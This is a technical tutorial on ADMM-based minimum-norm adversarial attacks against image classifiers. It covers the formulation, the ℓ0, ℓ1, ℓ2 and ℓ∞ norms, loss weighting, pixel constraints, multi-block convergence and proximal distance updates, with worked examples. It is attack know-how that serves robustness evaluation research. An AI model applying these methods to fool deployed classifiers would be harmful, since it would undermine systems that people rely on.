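# Finding minimum-norm adversarial examples with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM)

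## Minimum-norm adversarial examples and the ADMM method

An adversarial example is an input that differs slightly from an ordinary one but that a classifier, typically a neural network for images, assigns to a different class. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest such difference. One way to do this is with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), an optimisation algorithm from the 1970s. It handles the size of the difference and the classifier's output in separate steps, alternates between them, and forces the two results to agree.

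Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They made AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, label images it had recognised correctly as "ostrich", using changes that averaged about 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The direction of a change matters far more than its size. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left it at about half, even though the noise made the digits hard for a person to read.

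A targeted attack aims for one chosen wrong class, t, while an untargeted attack accepts any class other than the correct one, y. The smallest untargeted perturbation is therefore the smallest targeted perturbation across all wrong classes. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) treat an untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate alternative to running every targeted attack and keeping the closest result. They assume white-box access, meaning the attacker knows the network's architecture and all its parameters, and so can compute how any output responds to any pixel. They consider this realistic because an attacker without such access can often train a substitute network, attack it, and use the resulting adversarial examples against the original.

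### The minimum-norm problem

A classifier computes one raw score per class, called a logit. Write h_i(x) for the logit of class i on input x. A final softmax function turns the logits into probabilities without changing their order, so the class with the largest logit wins. For a target class t, the logit margin is

M_t(x) = max_{i≠t} h_i(x) − h_t(x),

the largest score among the other classes minus the target's own score. If a network gives "cat" 5.0, "dog" 3.2 and "ostrich" 1.1, the margin for "ostrich" is 3.9. A targeted attack succeeds when it pushes the margin below zero. Attacks tend to work with logits because probabilities saturate: Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ around the original image for a loss based on probabilities, against 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. A search that starts from the original image has almost nothing to follow.

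With the original image x fixed, and n the number of pixel values in it, the minimum-norm problem is

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ over δ, subject to M_t(x + δ) < 0 and x + δ ∈ [0,1]ⁿ.

The second constraint keeps the altered image valid. For an untargeted attack, the first constraint becomes h_y(x + δ) − max_{j≠y} h_j(x + δ) < 0. Some papers write ≤, which matters only for exact ties on the boundary between classes. Szegedy and colleagues posed the targeted version for one norm. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, still use essentially the same formulation for four norms.

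Those four norms measure size differently. The ℓ0 norm counts the entries of δ that are not zero, ℓ1 adds up their absolute values, ℓ2 is ordinary Euclidean length, and ℓ∞ is the largest absolute value. Two perturbations of a four-pixel image show how far they can disagree:

| δ | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

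The two perturbations are equal in ℓ2 norm, but the first is smaller in ℓ0 and ℓ1, and the second is smaller in ℓ∞. The literature calls ℓ0 a norm, although it is not strictly one, since doubling δ leaves the count of nonzero entries unchanged. Carlini and Wagner do not call any of these distances the best because, they argue, none perfectly measures what people perceive as similar.

### Smallest perturbation or fixed budget

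Much work on robustness poses a different problem. It fixes a budget ε in advance and looks for the worst perturbation within it:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0,1]ⁿ,

where L is a loss that grows as the classifier does worse on the correct label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built a method for training robust networks around this inner problem. They solve it by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly steps in a direction that raises the loss and then moves the result back to the nearest allowed point. This is comfortable ground for an optimiser: the objective has gradients and the constraint is a simple shape.

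The fixed-budget problem gives a yes or no for each image, which over a test set gives accuracy at one value of ε. The minimum-norm problem gives a distance for each image, so accuracy at any budget can be found by counting the distances that exceed it, without running the attack again. This is the main reason that Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, prefer minimum-norm attacks for evaluation. Accuracy at a single ε can mislead, because one network may be more robust than another to tiny perturbations but less robust to slightly larger ones. When Scionis and colleagues moved ε away from the usual reference value, 17 defences on CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small colour images) shifted by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking, and all ten models on ImageNet (a much larger collection of photographs) shifted by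 at least two places in the ℓ∞ ranking.

A fixed budget is still useful. Someone who trains a network against perturbations up to 8/255 per pixel wants to know whether the training worked at 8/255, and finding the smallest perturbation is an indirect way to check. The smallest perturbation is also harder to compute, as *AttackBench* (2024) points out, because the attack must both find a misclassified input and shrink the perturbation. Applied work often uses both approaches. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (Balli, Stendardo and colleagues, 2026) used a one-step attack at set perturbation sizes and Carlini and Wagner's minimum-norm attack to test a network that looks for faint objects in CT scans. The minimum-norm attack succeeded in close to half of the cases. Its failures in the rest are some evidence of robustness, but they give no distance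 with which to measure it.

### Why the minimum is hard to find

The norm is easy to handle because it has a simple formula, and ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ are convex, meaning that the function never rises above the straight line between two of its points. The range [0,1]ⁿ is convex too. The set of misclassified inputs has no such structure. Two images may both be classified as "ostrich" while their average is not, and the set may consist of many separate regions with curved and folded borders. No known formula for the set is simpler than the network, but an attacker can evaluate the logits at a point, compute their gradient there, and use it to choose the next point. The misclassification requirement has no gradient to follow because it is either met or not, so attacks replace it with a smoother function such as the logit margin.

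Finding minimum-norm adversarial examples is computationally hard in the worst case. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network built from ReLU units (which output max(x, 0)) has an adversarial example within a given distance. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation within a factor of 0.99 ln n of the smallest ℓ1 perturbation, where n is the number of neurons. Marro and Lombardi's proof uses networks that encode logical formulas, and they make no claim about how often trained networks resemble these.

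An attack can only give an upper bound on the minimum norm. If it finds an adversarial δ of length 0.06, the minimum is at most 0.06 and perhaps much less. If it finds nothing, the minimum could still be any size. A lower bound requires a proof that no adversarial example exists within some radius, and such proofs take a lot of computation or give loose bounds.

On very small networks, an exact solver can measure how far an attack's result is from the true minimum distance. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, trained a digit classifier with fewer than 100 hidden neurons, ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on ten images with nine targets each, and then used a verification program to close in on the true minimum. Under ℓ∞, the program finished on 38 of the 90 cases. In those cases, the attack's average distance was 0.042 and the true average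 was 0.038. In many of them, though, the true minimum was 30 or 40 per cent smaller than the attack's result because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum, and taking random steps before the descent did not help much. The 38 cases were probably the easier ones, as the attack's average over all 90 was 0.063. Marro and Lombardi later took the best result from seven attacks on small networks and overshot the true distance by only 2.04 to 4.65 per cent on average. That is reassuring for pools of attacks on small networks, but nobody can run the same check on networks of practical size.

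Szegedy and colleagues, and Carlini and Wagner after them, made the problem tractable by folding both aims into one objective, for instance

‖δ‖ₚ + c · loss(x + δ),

where the loss weight c sets the exchange rate between size and misclassification. Much then hangs on c. On handwritten digits Carlini and Wagner found that their ℓ2 attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, while above 1 it always succeeded but returned larger perturbations than necessary, so they search for a suitable c for every image. A single gradient step also has to serve two functions with very different shapes, one with an exact formula and one buried in a network. ADMM lets an attack handle them separately.

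### From the Lagrangian to ADMM

ADMM needs the problem in a form with two copies of the unknown:

minimise f(δ) + g(z) subject to δ = z.

In an attack, δ and z are two copies of the perturbation. The function f(δ) is the norm of δ, and g(z) is zero when x + z is a valid image that the network misclassifies as required, and infinite otherwise. The difficulty lies in the constraint δ = z. Without it, the problem would split into two independent problems, where δ = 0 minimizes f and any z that produces a valid image misclassified as required minimizes g.

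The Lagrangian turns the constraint into a charge. It adds a term with a vector λ, the dual variable, which acts as a list of prices, one for each pixel value on which the copies might differ:

L₀(δ, z, λ) = f(δ) + g(z) + λᵀ(δ − z).

For any fixed multipliers λ, the minimum of L₀ over δ and z cannot exceed the true optimum, because the added term is zero whenever δ = z. Dual ascent is a method for maximising this lower bound over λ. Each round minimises L₀ over δ and z, then updates the multipliers by λ ← λ + α(δ − z), with a step size α > 0. At any pixel where δ exceeds z, the multiplier increases, and the next minimisation favours a smaller δ and a larger z there.

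When the multipliers λ are fixed, δ and z do not interact, so we can minimise over each separately. This makes dual ascent appealing, but the method breaks easily. For example, if f is the ℓ1 norm and any λᵢ exceeds 1 in absolute value, |δᵢ| + λᵢδᵢ has no minimum, because it keeps decreasing as δᵢ moves further in the direction opposite to the sign of λᵢ.

The augmented Lagrangian repairs this with a quadratic term,

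L_ρ(δ, z, λ) = f(δ) + g(z) + λᵀ(δ − z) + (ρ/2)‖δ − z‖₂²,

in which ρ > 0 is the penalty parameter. The new term is zero when the copies agree, so the solution stays the same, but a large disagreement now costs more than any linear price can pay back. Magnus Hestenes and Michael Powell proposed the resulting algorithm, the method of multipliers, in the late 1960s. It minimises L_ρ over δ and z together and then sets λ ← λ + ρ(δ − z). The choice of ρ as the step size has a reason. If f is differentiable, the minimisation leaves ∇f(δ) + λ + ρ(δ − z) = 0, and in terms of the updated prices this reads ∇f(δ) + λ = 0, exactly the condition that the ordinary Lagrangian imposes on δ at a solution. Only the agreement of the copies remains to be achieved.

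When expanded, the quadratic term contains the product −ρδᵀz. This product couples the copies δ and z, so the joint minimisation no longer splits in two. ADMM instead minimises over δ with z fixed, then over z with the new δ fixed. It updates the multipliers after one such pair of steps, without repeating the steps until they converge.

The formulas become shorter with the scaled dual variable s = λ/ρ. Completing the square merges the price term and the quadratic term into (ρ/2)‖δ − z + s‖₂², apart from a constant, and one iteration of ADMM reads:

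δ ← argmin over δ of f(δ) + (ρ/2)‖δ − z + s‖₂²

z ← argmin over z of g(z) + (ρ/2)‖δ − z + s‖₂²

s ← s + δ − z

Each line uses the newest values from the lines above it. If s starts at zero, it is the running sum of all past disagreements.

The first two lines have the same shape. For a function f and a point v, the proximal operator is

prox_{f,ρ}(v) = argmin over δ of f(δ) + (ρ/2)‖δ − v‖₂²,

the point that best trades a low value of f against closeness to v. The first update is the proximal operator of f at z − s, and the second is that of g at δ + s. When a function is zero on a set and infinite outside it, its proximal operator returns the point of the set nearest to v, whatever the value of ρ. For the common norms it has simple solutions. For a g that contains a neural network it does not, and the z-update carries most of the difficulty of an attack.

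For example, suppose an image has a single pixel and the classifier's prediction changes once that pixel rises by 0.4. Let f(δ) = δ² and ρ = 1. The first update is then δ = (z − s)/3, and the second returns δ + s or 0.4, whichever is larger. Starting from zero, z jumps to 0.4 in the first iteration and stays there, while δ takes the values 0, 0.27, 0.31, 0.34 and so on towards 0.4. The dual variable s drives this increase in δ by accumulating the differences δ − z, which take it from −0.4 after the first iteration towards −0.8. If s were fixed at zero, δ would stop at 0.13 and remain below z.

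Roland Glowinski and Americo Marrocco, and independently Daniel Gabay and Bertrand Mercier, introduced ADMM in the mid-1970s, and mathematicians had worked out most of its basic theory by the mid-1990s. In a long review, *Distributed Optimization and Statistical Learning via the Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers*, Boyd, Parikh and colleagues (2011) argued that ADMM suited the large problems of modern statistics and machine learning. The review contained no new theorems, but much of ADMM's present popularity is due to it. Its basic convergence result assumes that f and g are both convex, but in an attack g is not convex. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2018) nevertheless applied ADMM to adversarial examples in *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, because they wanted one framework for all four norms in which little but the distance update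 has to change.

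## Splitting the attack into two subproblems

Zhao and colleagues give the norm to the distance copy δ and everything that involves the network to the classifier copy z:

minimise D(δ) + g(z) over δ and z, subject to δ = z and x + z ∈ [0,1]ⁿ.

D measures the size of the perturbation. It is the ℓ0, ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm, or the square of the ℓ2 norm, which ranks perturbations in the same order as the norm itself and is easier to differentiate. The function g is at first an indicator, equal to zero when M_t(x + z) ≤ 0 and infinite otherwise. The 2018 paper writes this split for whole images. Zhao, Xu and colleagues, in *Reinforced Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks Using ADMM*, a shorter companion paper on ℓ2 and ℓ0, write it for perturbations, as above. The augmented Lagrangian in scaled form is

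L_ρ(δ, z, s) = D(δ) + g(z) + (ρ/2)‖δ − z + s‖₂² − (ρ/2)‖s‖₂²,

and each iteration has two minimisations to carry out:

distance subproblem: minimise D(δ) + (ρ/2)‖δ − (z − s)‖₂² over δ

classifier subproblem: minimise g(z) + (ρ/2)‖z − (δ + s)‖₂² over z, with x + z ∈ [0,1]ⁿ

The distance subproblem does not involve the network. It is convex for ℓ1, squared ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and the quadratic term makes its solution unique. For ℓ0 it is not convex, but it separates into one small problem per pixel value, each of which can be solved exactly. The classifier subproblem is non-convex and has the same form for every norm.

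With the indicator in place, the classifier subproblem is to find the misclassified image nearest to x + δ + s in Euclidean distance. This is itself a minimum-norm ℓ2 attack from a different starting image. The split has so far not made an ℓ2 attack any easier, since every iteration includes a problem as hard as the original. For other norms, it at least replaces an awkward distance with a smooth one.

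### From an indicator to a weighted loss

Because the indicator has no gradient to follow, Zhao and colleagues replace it with the loss from Carlini and Wagner's attack,

g(z) = c·max(M_t(x + z), −κ),

where c is the loss weight and κ, usually zero, sets how far past the boundary the loss keeps pushing. Take κ = 0 and the earlier network, whose margin for "ostrich" was 3.9. With c = 0.5 the loss is 1.95. If a perturbation brings the margin down to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.05, and once the margin is negative the loss is zero. The indicator would have been infinite in the first two cases.

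This loss has a gradient almost everywhere, so the classifier subproblem can be tackled with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts its step size to each variable. The subproblem is still non-convex. For a smooth network, a large enough ρ could make it convex by adding upward curvature, but with a ReLU network the margin can have concave kinks that no quadratic term removes.

The replacement also changes the problem. When the two copies agree, the solver is minimising

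D(δ) + c·max(M_t(x + δ), 0),

the weighted sum that Carlini and Wagner minimise without any splitting. Success is no longer a requirement. The solver may prefer a tiny perturbation that fails and simply pay the loss, and whether it does so depends on c.

### How large the loss weight has to be

In the earlier single-pixel example, the prediction changes when the pixel rises by 0.4. Let D(δ) = δ² and let the margin be 4 − 10δ. Below the boundary, the objective is δ² + c(4 − 10δ), which is smallest at δ = 5c. With c = 0.04, the solver stops at δ = 0.2, halfway to the boundary, and the attack fails. With c = 0.08, it reaches 0.4. For any larger c, the minimum stays at 0.4, because beyond the boundary the loss is zero and the objective is just δ², which increases with δ.

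Such a penalty is called exact in optimisation theory, meaning that some finite weight gives the same solution as the hard requirement. Many penalties are not exact. If the loss were the square of the margin, the minimum in the example would lie at 40c/(1 + 100c), which is 0.396 for c = 1 and stays below 0.4 for every finite c.

If the true minimiser of the weighted objective for a given c is a successful perturbation, counting a tie as success, then no other successful perturbation is smaller. This is because every successful perturbation has zero loss, so their objective values differ only by their size.

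The other question is whether such a c exists. Carlini and Wagner state that it does, without giving conditions. A standard sufficient condition is that D does not change arbitrarily fast and that the margin of a failing image is at least some fixed positive multiple of its distance from the nearest successful one. The second requirement fails if the margin flattens out just before the boundary, as the squared loss does. ReLU networks meet it because their logits are piecewise linear, provided that at least one valid image belongs to the target class. The ℓ0 count violates the first requirement because it changes in jumps, but a different argument works. Perturbations that change too few pixels to succeed all have margins above some positive value, so a large enough c makes their penalty exceed the reduction in pixel count.

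This reasoning applies to the true minimum, but Adam finds a local one. If the margin has a local minimum above zero, descent can settle there however large c is. In practice, a very large c also led to the needlessly large perturbations mentioned earlier, although it is harmless in theory. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the first steps of gradient descent, which go wherever the loss falls most easily and ignore the distance. They therefore use the smallest c that succeeds. In 70 per cent of cases, the resulting perturbation was within 5 per cent of the smallest that any c produced, and in 98 per cent of cases it was within 30 per cent.

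For the ℓ2 attack, Zhao and colleagues use the same rule inside each ADMM iteration. They start from c = 0.001 and run nine steps of binary search for the smallest c that brings the loss in the classifier subproblem to zero, raising c after a failure and lowering it after a success. By the argument above, if Adam found the true minimum for that c, the result would be the misclassified image nearest to x + δ + s, which is also the solution to the subproblem with the indicator. The weighted loss in the ℓ2 attack is therefore mainly a way to approximate the hard requirement.

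The attacks for the other norms do not use this search. The ℓ0 attack fixes c and searches over ρ instead, while the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks fix both. The solution of the classifier subproblem depends only on the ratio c/ρ. In the ℓ1 experiments, c is 2 for handwritten digits, 40 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for ImageNet, but ρ rises too, so the ratio stays between 0.1 and 0.2.

### Three places for the pixel limits

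The split must also enforce the requirement that x + δ be a valid image. Carlini and Wagner tried three ways of doing this in their unsplit attack: clipping the image after every gradient step, building the clipping into the loss, and changing variables so that no invalid image can arise. With the logit-margin loss, all three always succeeded on handwritten digits. For randomly chosen target classes, the average ℓ2 distance was 3.41 with clipping after each step, 4.11 with clipping inside the loss, and 3.47 with the change of variables. Clipping inside the loss did worst, probably because a pixel pushed far out of range has zero gradient and so cannot be moved back. The other two gave similar distances. In ADMM, the choice of which subproblem enforces the constraint mainly affects how easy each subproblem is to solve.

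The 2018 attack changes variables in the classifier copy. It sets

z = ½(tanh q + 1) − x

for a free vector q, with tanh acting on each entry. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, x + z always lies between 0 and 1. The augmented Lagrangian becomes

L_ρ(δ, q, s) = D(δ) + c·max(M_t(½(tanh q + 1)), −κ) + (ρ/2)‖δ + x − ½(tanh q + 1) + s‖₂² − (ρ/2)‖s‖₂².

Adam can now search over q without any constraint, and the distance subproblem stays as simple as before. But the quadratic term is convex in z and not in q, and pixels near the limits respond less to changes in q. A small change in q moves a pixel of value p by 2p(1 − p) times as much, so a pixel at 0.01 moves about 25 times less than one at 0.5. In images of handwritten digits, most pixels are black and therefore exactly at the limit.

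Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Adversarial Attack*, give the pixel limits a copy of their own. Their attack adds a penalty that confines the perturbation to a few groups of pixels, and no simple formula handles the distance, this penalty and the pixel limits all at once. So they use a distance copy δ, a clipped copy w and a group copy y, and tie each of them to z. Write G for the group penalty, and B(w) for the function that is zero when x + w ∈ [0,1]ⁿ and infinite otherwise. With a scaled dual variable for each tie, the augmented Lagrangian is

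L_ρ = D(δ) + B(w) + G(y) + c·max(M_t(x + z), −κ) + (ρ/2)(‖δ − z + s‖₂² + ‖w − z + s_w‖₂² + ‖y − z + s_y‖₂²) − (ρ/2)(‖s‖₂² + ‖s_w‖₂² + ‖s_y‖₂²).

The update of w clips each entry so that the perturbed pixel stays between 0 and 1. If a pixel has value 0.9, its entry in w must lie between −0.9 and 0.1, so a proposed change of 0.25 becomes 0.1. The classifier copy z now has no limits on its values, so the change of variables is unnecessary. However, the method must store another copy of the image and another dual variable, and bring two more sets of values into agreement.

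Without the group penalty, the clipped copy is superfluous. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples*, put the limits into the distance subproblem:

L_ρ(δ, z, s) = D(δ) + B(δ) + c·max(M_t(x + z), −κ) + (ρ/2)‖δ − z + s‖₂² − (ρ/2)‖s‖₂².

Xu and colleagues had already done the same in a second pass of their attack, which refines a perturbation after fixing the pixels it may change. For squared ℓ2 and ℓ1, the limits add almost no computation. The distance subproblem splits into a one-variable convex problem for each pixel value, and the best allowed value is the one closest to the unrestricted minimum. The solver can therefore find the unrestricted minimum and clip it to the limits. The ℓ0 count is not convex, so clipping does not automatically work for it.

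The 2019 paper uses the letters δ and z the other way round and puts a weight γ on the distance instead of c on the loss, so c corresponds to 1/γ. Its loss uses log-probabilities because the attack is meant for networks that reveal only their outputs. This doesn't change the margin, because the logarithm of a softmax probability is the logit minus a term common to all classes, and that term cancels when one class's value is subtracted from another's.

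In both papers, the function B also limits the change to any single pixel to ε. In the 2019 experiments, ε is 1 for the two sets of small images, where it has no effect. For ImageNet it is 0.05, and the attack looks for the smallest perturbation within that limit.

The placement also determines which copy gives a valid image before the two copies agree. In the 2018 attack, it is z, the copy the network evaluates. In the 2019 attack, it is δ, so the network may have to evaluate x + z with some pixels below 0 or above 1.

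### Why the extra copies still form two blocks

ADMM as described so far alternates between two sets of variables. The attack of Xu and colleagues has four, but it is still ordinary ADMM because they can be grouped into two blocks. The first block stacks δ, w and y into one long vector, the second is z, and the constraint is (δ, w, y) = (z, z, z). For a given z, every term of the augmented Lagrangian contains at most one of δ, w and y, so minimising over all three together is the same as minimising over each separately, in any order or in parallel.

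This would fail if the copies were also tied to one another, say by the constraint δ = w. The quadratic term for that constraint would contain the product of δ and w, so updating them one after the other would no longer minimise over both jointly.

Such sequential updates with three or more blocks worked well in some applications, and for years nobody knew whether they always converge on convex problems. Chen, He and colleagues (2013), in *The Direct Extension of ADMM for Multi-block Convex Minimization Problems is Not Necessarily Convergent*, settled the question with a tiny example. It has three unknown numbers, nothing to minimise, and three equations:

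u₁ + u₂ + u₃ = 0

u₁ + u₂ + 2u₃ = 0

u₁ + 2u₂ + 2u₃ = 0

The only solution is u₁ = u₂ = u₃ = 0. Each iteration updates u₁, u₂ and u₃ in turn and then the dual variables, which multiplies the current values by a fixed matrix. The largest eigenvalues of this matrix have absolute value 1.028, so from most starting points the error eventually grows by nearly 3 per cent per iteration, doubling about every 25 iterations. Changing the penalty parameter does not prevent this, because with no objective it only rescales the dual variables.

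The updates can diverge even when there is an objective. Chen and colleagues added 0.05(u₁² + u₂² + u₃²), which makes the problem strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. With a penalty parameter of 1, the updates still diverged from some starting points. In *The direct extension of ADMM for three-block separable convex minimization models*, Cai, Han and Yuan (2014) prove that three blocks do converge if one of the functions is strongly convex, but the example shows that this cannot hold for every penalty parameter. In *Convergence analysis of the direct extension of ADMM for multiple-block separable convex minimization*, Tao and Yuan (2016) also look for conditions on both the problem and the parameter.

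Chen and colleagues also proved that three-block ADMM reduces to ordinary ADMM when the constraint coefficients of two consecutive blocks are orthogonal. The variable copies in Xu and colleagues' attack have this property, because δ, w and y each appear in a different set of equations. The attack therefore avoids this kind of divergence without any condition on ρ, but the convex theory still doesn't cover it because the z-update contains the network.

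## The distance update for each norm

For most norms, the solution of the distance subproblem is a short formula. Write v for z − s. The new distance copy is the δ that minimises

D(δ) + (ρ/2)‖δ − v‖₂²,

in other words the proximal operator of D at v. A large ρ keeps δ close to v, and a small ρ lets the norm pull it further towards zero.

The quadratic term is a sum with one term per pixel value. If D is also such a sum, the minimization splits into a separate one-variable problem for each entry of δ. Parikh and Boyd (2013) discuss this property first in *Proximal Algorithms*, a long survey of proximal operators, and give formulas for several norms. ℓ0, ℓ1 and squared ℓ2 split this way, but ℓ∞ does not, because it depends on whichever entry is largest in absolute value.

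The examples below use v = (3, 1, −0.5) and ρ = 1 unless stated otherwise. These round numbers make the arithmetic easier to follow, although a pixel on a scale from 0 to 1 cannot change by 3. The pixel limits come in later.

### Squared ℓ2, ℓ1 and the elastic net

For squared ℓ2, each entry minimises δᵢ² + (ρ/2)(δᵢ − vᵢ)². The derivative is 2δᵢ + ρ(δᵢ − vᵢ), and setting it to zero gives

δ = ρv/(2 + ρ).

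In the example this is a third of v, or (1, 0.33, −0.17). Every entry shrinks by the same factor and none becomes exactly zero. Zhao and colleagues fix ρ at 20 in their ℓ2 experiments, so each update keeps 91 per cent of v. They write the formula for whole images, so the new image is a weighted average of 20 parts x + v and 2 parts original image.

For the ℓ2 norm without the square, the update is (1 − 1/(ρ‖v‖₂))v when ‖v‖₂ exceeds 1/ρ, and zero otherwise. This shortens v by a fixed length, 1/ρ, instead of by a fixed proportion as with the squared norm, so it can reduce a small perturbation to zero. In the example, v has length 3.20 and the result, (2.06, 0.69, −0.34), has length 2.20.

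For ℓ1, each entry minimises |δᵢ| + (ρ/2)(δᵢ − vᵢ)². Where δᵢ is positive, the slope is 1 + ρ(δᵢ − vᵢ), which is zero at δᵢ = vᵢ − 1/ρ. That point is positive only if vᵢ > 1/ρ. The mirror-image case gives vᵢ + 1/ρ when vᵢ < −1/ρ. For any vᵢ in between, the cost rises in both directions from zero, so zero is the minimum. In one line,

δᵢ = sign(vᵢ) · max(|vᵢ| − 1/ρ, 0).

This is soft thresholding. In the example, the threshold is 1 and the result is (2, 0, 0). In their ℓ1 experiments, Zhao and colleagues set ρ to 10 for handwritten digits, 300 for CIFAR-10 and 2,000 for ImageNet, so the thresholds are 0.1, 0.0033 and 0.0005. An 8-bit image has 255 steps between black and white, so the threshold is about 25 steps for handwritten digits and about an eighth of a step for ImageNet.

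Soft thresholding takes 1/ρ off the magnitude of every entry that survives, but this doesn't leave the final perturbation too small, because v includes the dual variable. Once the copies agree and the iterates stop changing, v equals δ − s. For a positive surviving entry, s has settled at −1/ρ, so v exceeds δ by exactly the amount that the threshold removes. The dual variable also offset the shrinkage in the single-pixel example with squared ℓ2, where s tended towards −0.8. There v tended towards 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, and the update took a third of that, which is 0.4.

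The elastic net combines the ℓ1 and squared ℓ2 penalties, D(δ) = ‖δ‖₁ + (β/2)‖δ‖₂², where β ≥ 0 sets the weight of the squared ℓ2 term. Where δᵢ is positive, the slope is 1 + βδᵢ + ρ(δᵢ − vᵢ), so the minimum is at (ρvᵢ − 1)/(ρ + β). This is the soft-thresholded value multiplied by ρ/(ρ + β), so the elastic net sets the same entries to zero as ℓ1 does and shrinks the others further. With β = 1, the example gives (1, 0, 0).

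### ℓ0

The ℓ0 count charges 1 for any nonzero entry, whatever its size. If δᵢ is going to be nonzero, it may as well equal vᵢ, which makes the quadratic term vanish and leaves a cost of 1. If δᵢ is zero, the cost is (ρ/2)vᵢ². The update therefore keeps vᵢ unchanged if

vᵢ² > 2/ρ

and sets it to zero if vᵢ² is smaller. At equality both choices are optimal. This is hard thresholding, and in the example it gives (3, 0, 0), because 9 is greater than 2 while 1 and 0.25 are not.

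The count is not convex. As an entry goes from 0 to 3, its count jumps to 1 as soon as it leaves 0, whereas convexity would allow at most 0.5 at the halfway point. The update is still exact because the problem separates by entry, and each entry has only two candidates to compare. If the entries interacted, a solver might have to compare all 2ⁿ patterns of zero and nonzero entries. Zhao and colleagues prove the rule by fixing the number of zeros, k, instead of treating each entry separately. The best vector with k zeros sets the k entries of v that are smallest in magnitude to zero and copies the rest, and the objective is lowest when k is the number of entries whose squares are below 2/ρ.

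This doesn't make the ℓ0 attack as a whole easy, because the network's output still depends on the pixels jointly. Hard thresholding is also less well behaved than the other updates. The proximal operator of a convex function never moves two points further apart, but with ρ = 1, hard thresholding sends 1.41 to 0 and leaves 1.42 unchanged. A tiny change in v can therefore determine whether a pixel is perturbed.

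The rule also sets a minimum size of √(2/ρ) for every nonzero entry of δ. Zhao and colleagues start their search over ρ at 3 for handwritten digits and 40 for CIFAR-10, so the minimum is initially 0.82 for the digits and 0.22 for CIFAR-10. They find that lowering ρ gives fewer but larger changes, while raising it makes the attack succeed more often but changes more pixel values. The norm counts these values separately, three per pixel in a colour image, and counting whole pixels requires a group penalty.

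### ℓ∞ by sorting

As Zhao and colleagues say, the ℓ∞ update has no closed form, but Linehan and Balan (2024) give a short exact procedure for it in *Approximation of the Proximal Operator of the ℓ∞ Norm*. Zhao and colleagues mention the optimality conditions as a possible route but use Adam instead, with 1,000 steps for this subproblem in each of 100 ADMM iterations.

Suppose first that the largest absolute value in δ may be at most t. The best δ is then v with every entry capped at t in absolute value, since entries already below t cost nothing extra. Only t remains unknown, and the cost is

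t + (ρ/2) Σᵢ max(|vᵢ| − t, 0)².

Lowering t by a small amount saves that amount in the first term. In the second, it costs the same amount multiplied by ρ and by the total excess, meaning the sum of max(|vᵢ| − t, 0) over all entries. The two balance when

Σᵢ max(|vᵢ| − t, 0) = 1/ρ.

If the absolute values in v sum to at most 1/ρ, the update returns zero for every entry, because the excess is at most 1/ρ even at t = 0.

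Otherwise, a sort finds t. Let a₁ ≥ a₂ ≥ … be the absolute values of v in descending order. If exactly k entries exceed the cap, the balance condition gives

t = (a₁ + … + aₖ − 1/ρ)/k.

The procedure tries k = 1, 2 and so on until t lies between aₖ₊₁ and aₖ, as the assumption requires. In the example, k = 1 gives t = 3 − 1 = 2, which lies between 1 and 3, so the search ends and the update is (2, 1, −0.5). With ρ = 0.4, the excess must be 2.5. Then k = 1 gives t = 0.5, which fails because the second entry, 1, also exceeds it. Trying k = 2 gives t = (4 − 2.5)/2 = 0.75, and the update is (0.75, 0.75, −0.5).

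The Moreau decomposition leads to the same result and links the updates for the different norms. For any norm, it says that

v = prox(v) + Π(v),

where prox(v) is the update and Π(v) is the point nearest to v among those whose dual norm is at most 1/ρ. The dual norm of w is the largest value that wᵀδ can take when ‖δ‖ ≤ 1. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, and ℓ2 is its own dual.

The ℓ∞ update therefore subtracts from v the nearest point whose absolute values add up to at most 1/ρ. In the example with ρ = 1, that point is (1, 0, 0), which leaves (2, 1, −0.5) as before. The ℓ1 update subtracts the nearest point whose entries all lie between −1 and 1. That point is (1, 1, −0.5), which leaves (2, 0, 0). The update for the plain ℓ2 norm subtracts a vector of length 1 in the direction of v. The decomposition requires a convex function, so it does not apply to ℓ0.

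Soft-thresholding finds the nearest point for the ℓ∞ update, with the threshold chosen so that the absolute values of the result add up to 1/ρ. Linehan and Balan prove that this threshold equals t. An attacker who already has code for projecting onto an ℓ1 budget, a common routine in fixed-budget attacks, can use it to compute the ℓ∞ update with one extra subtraction.

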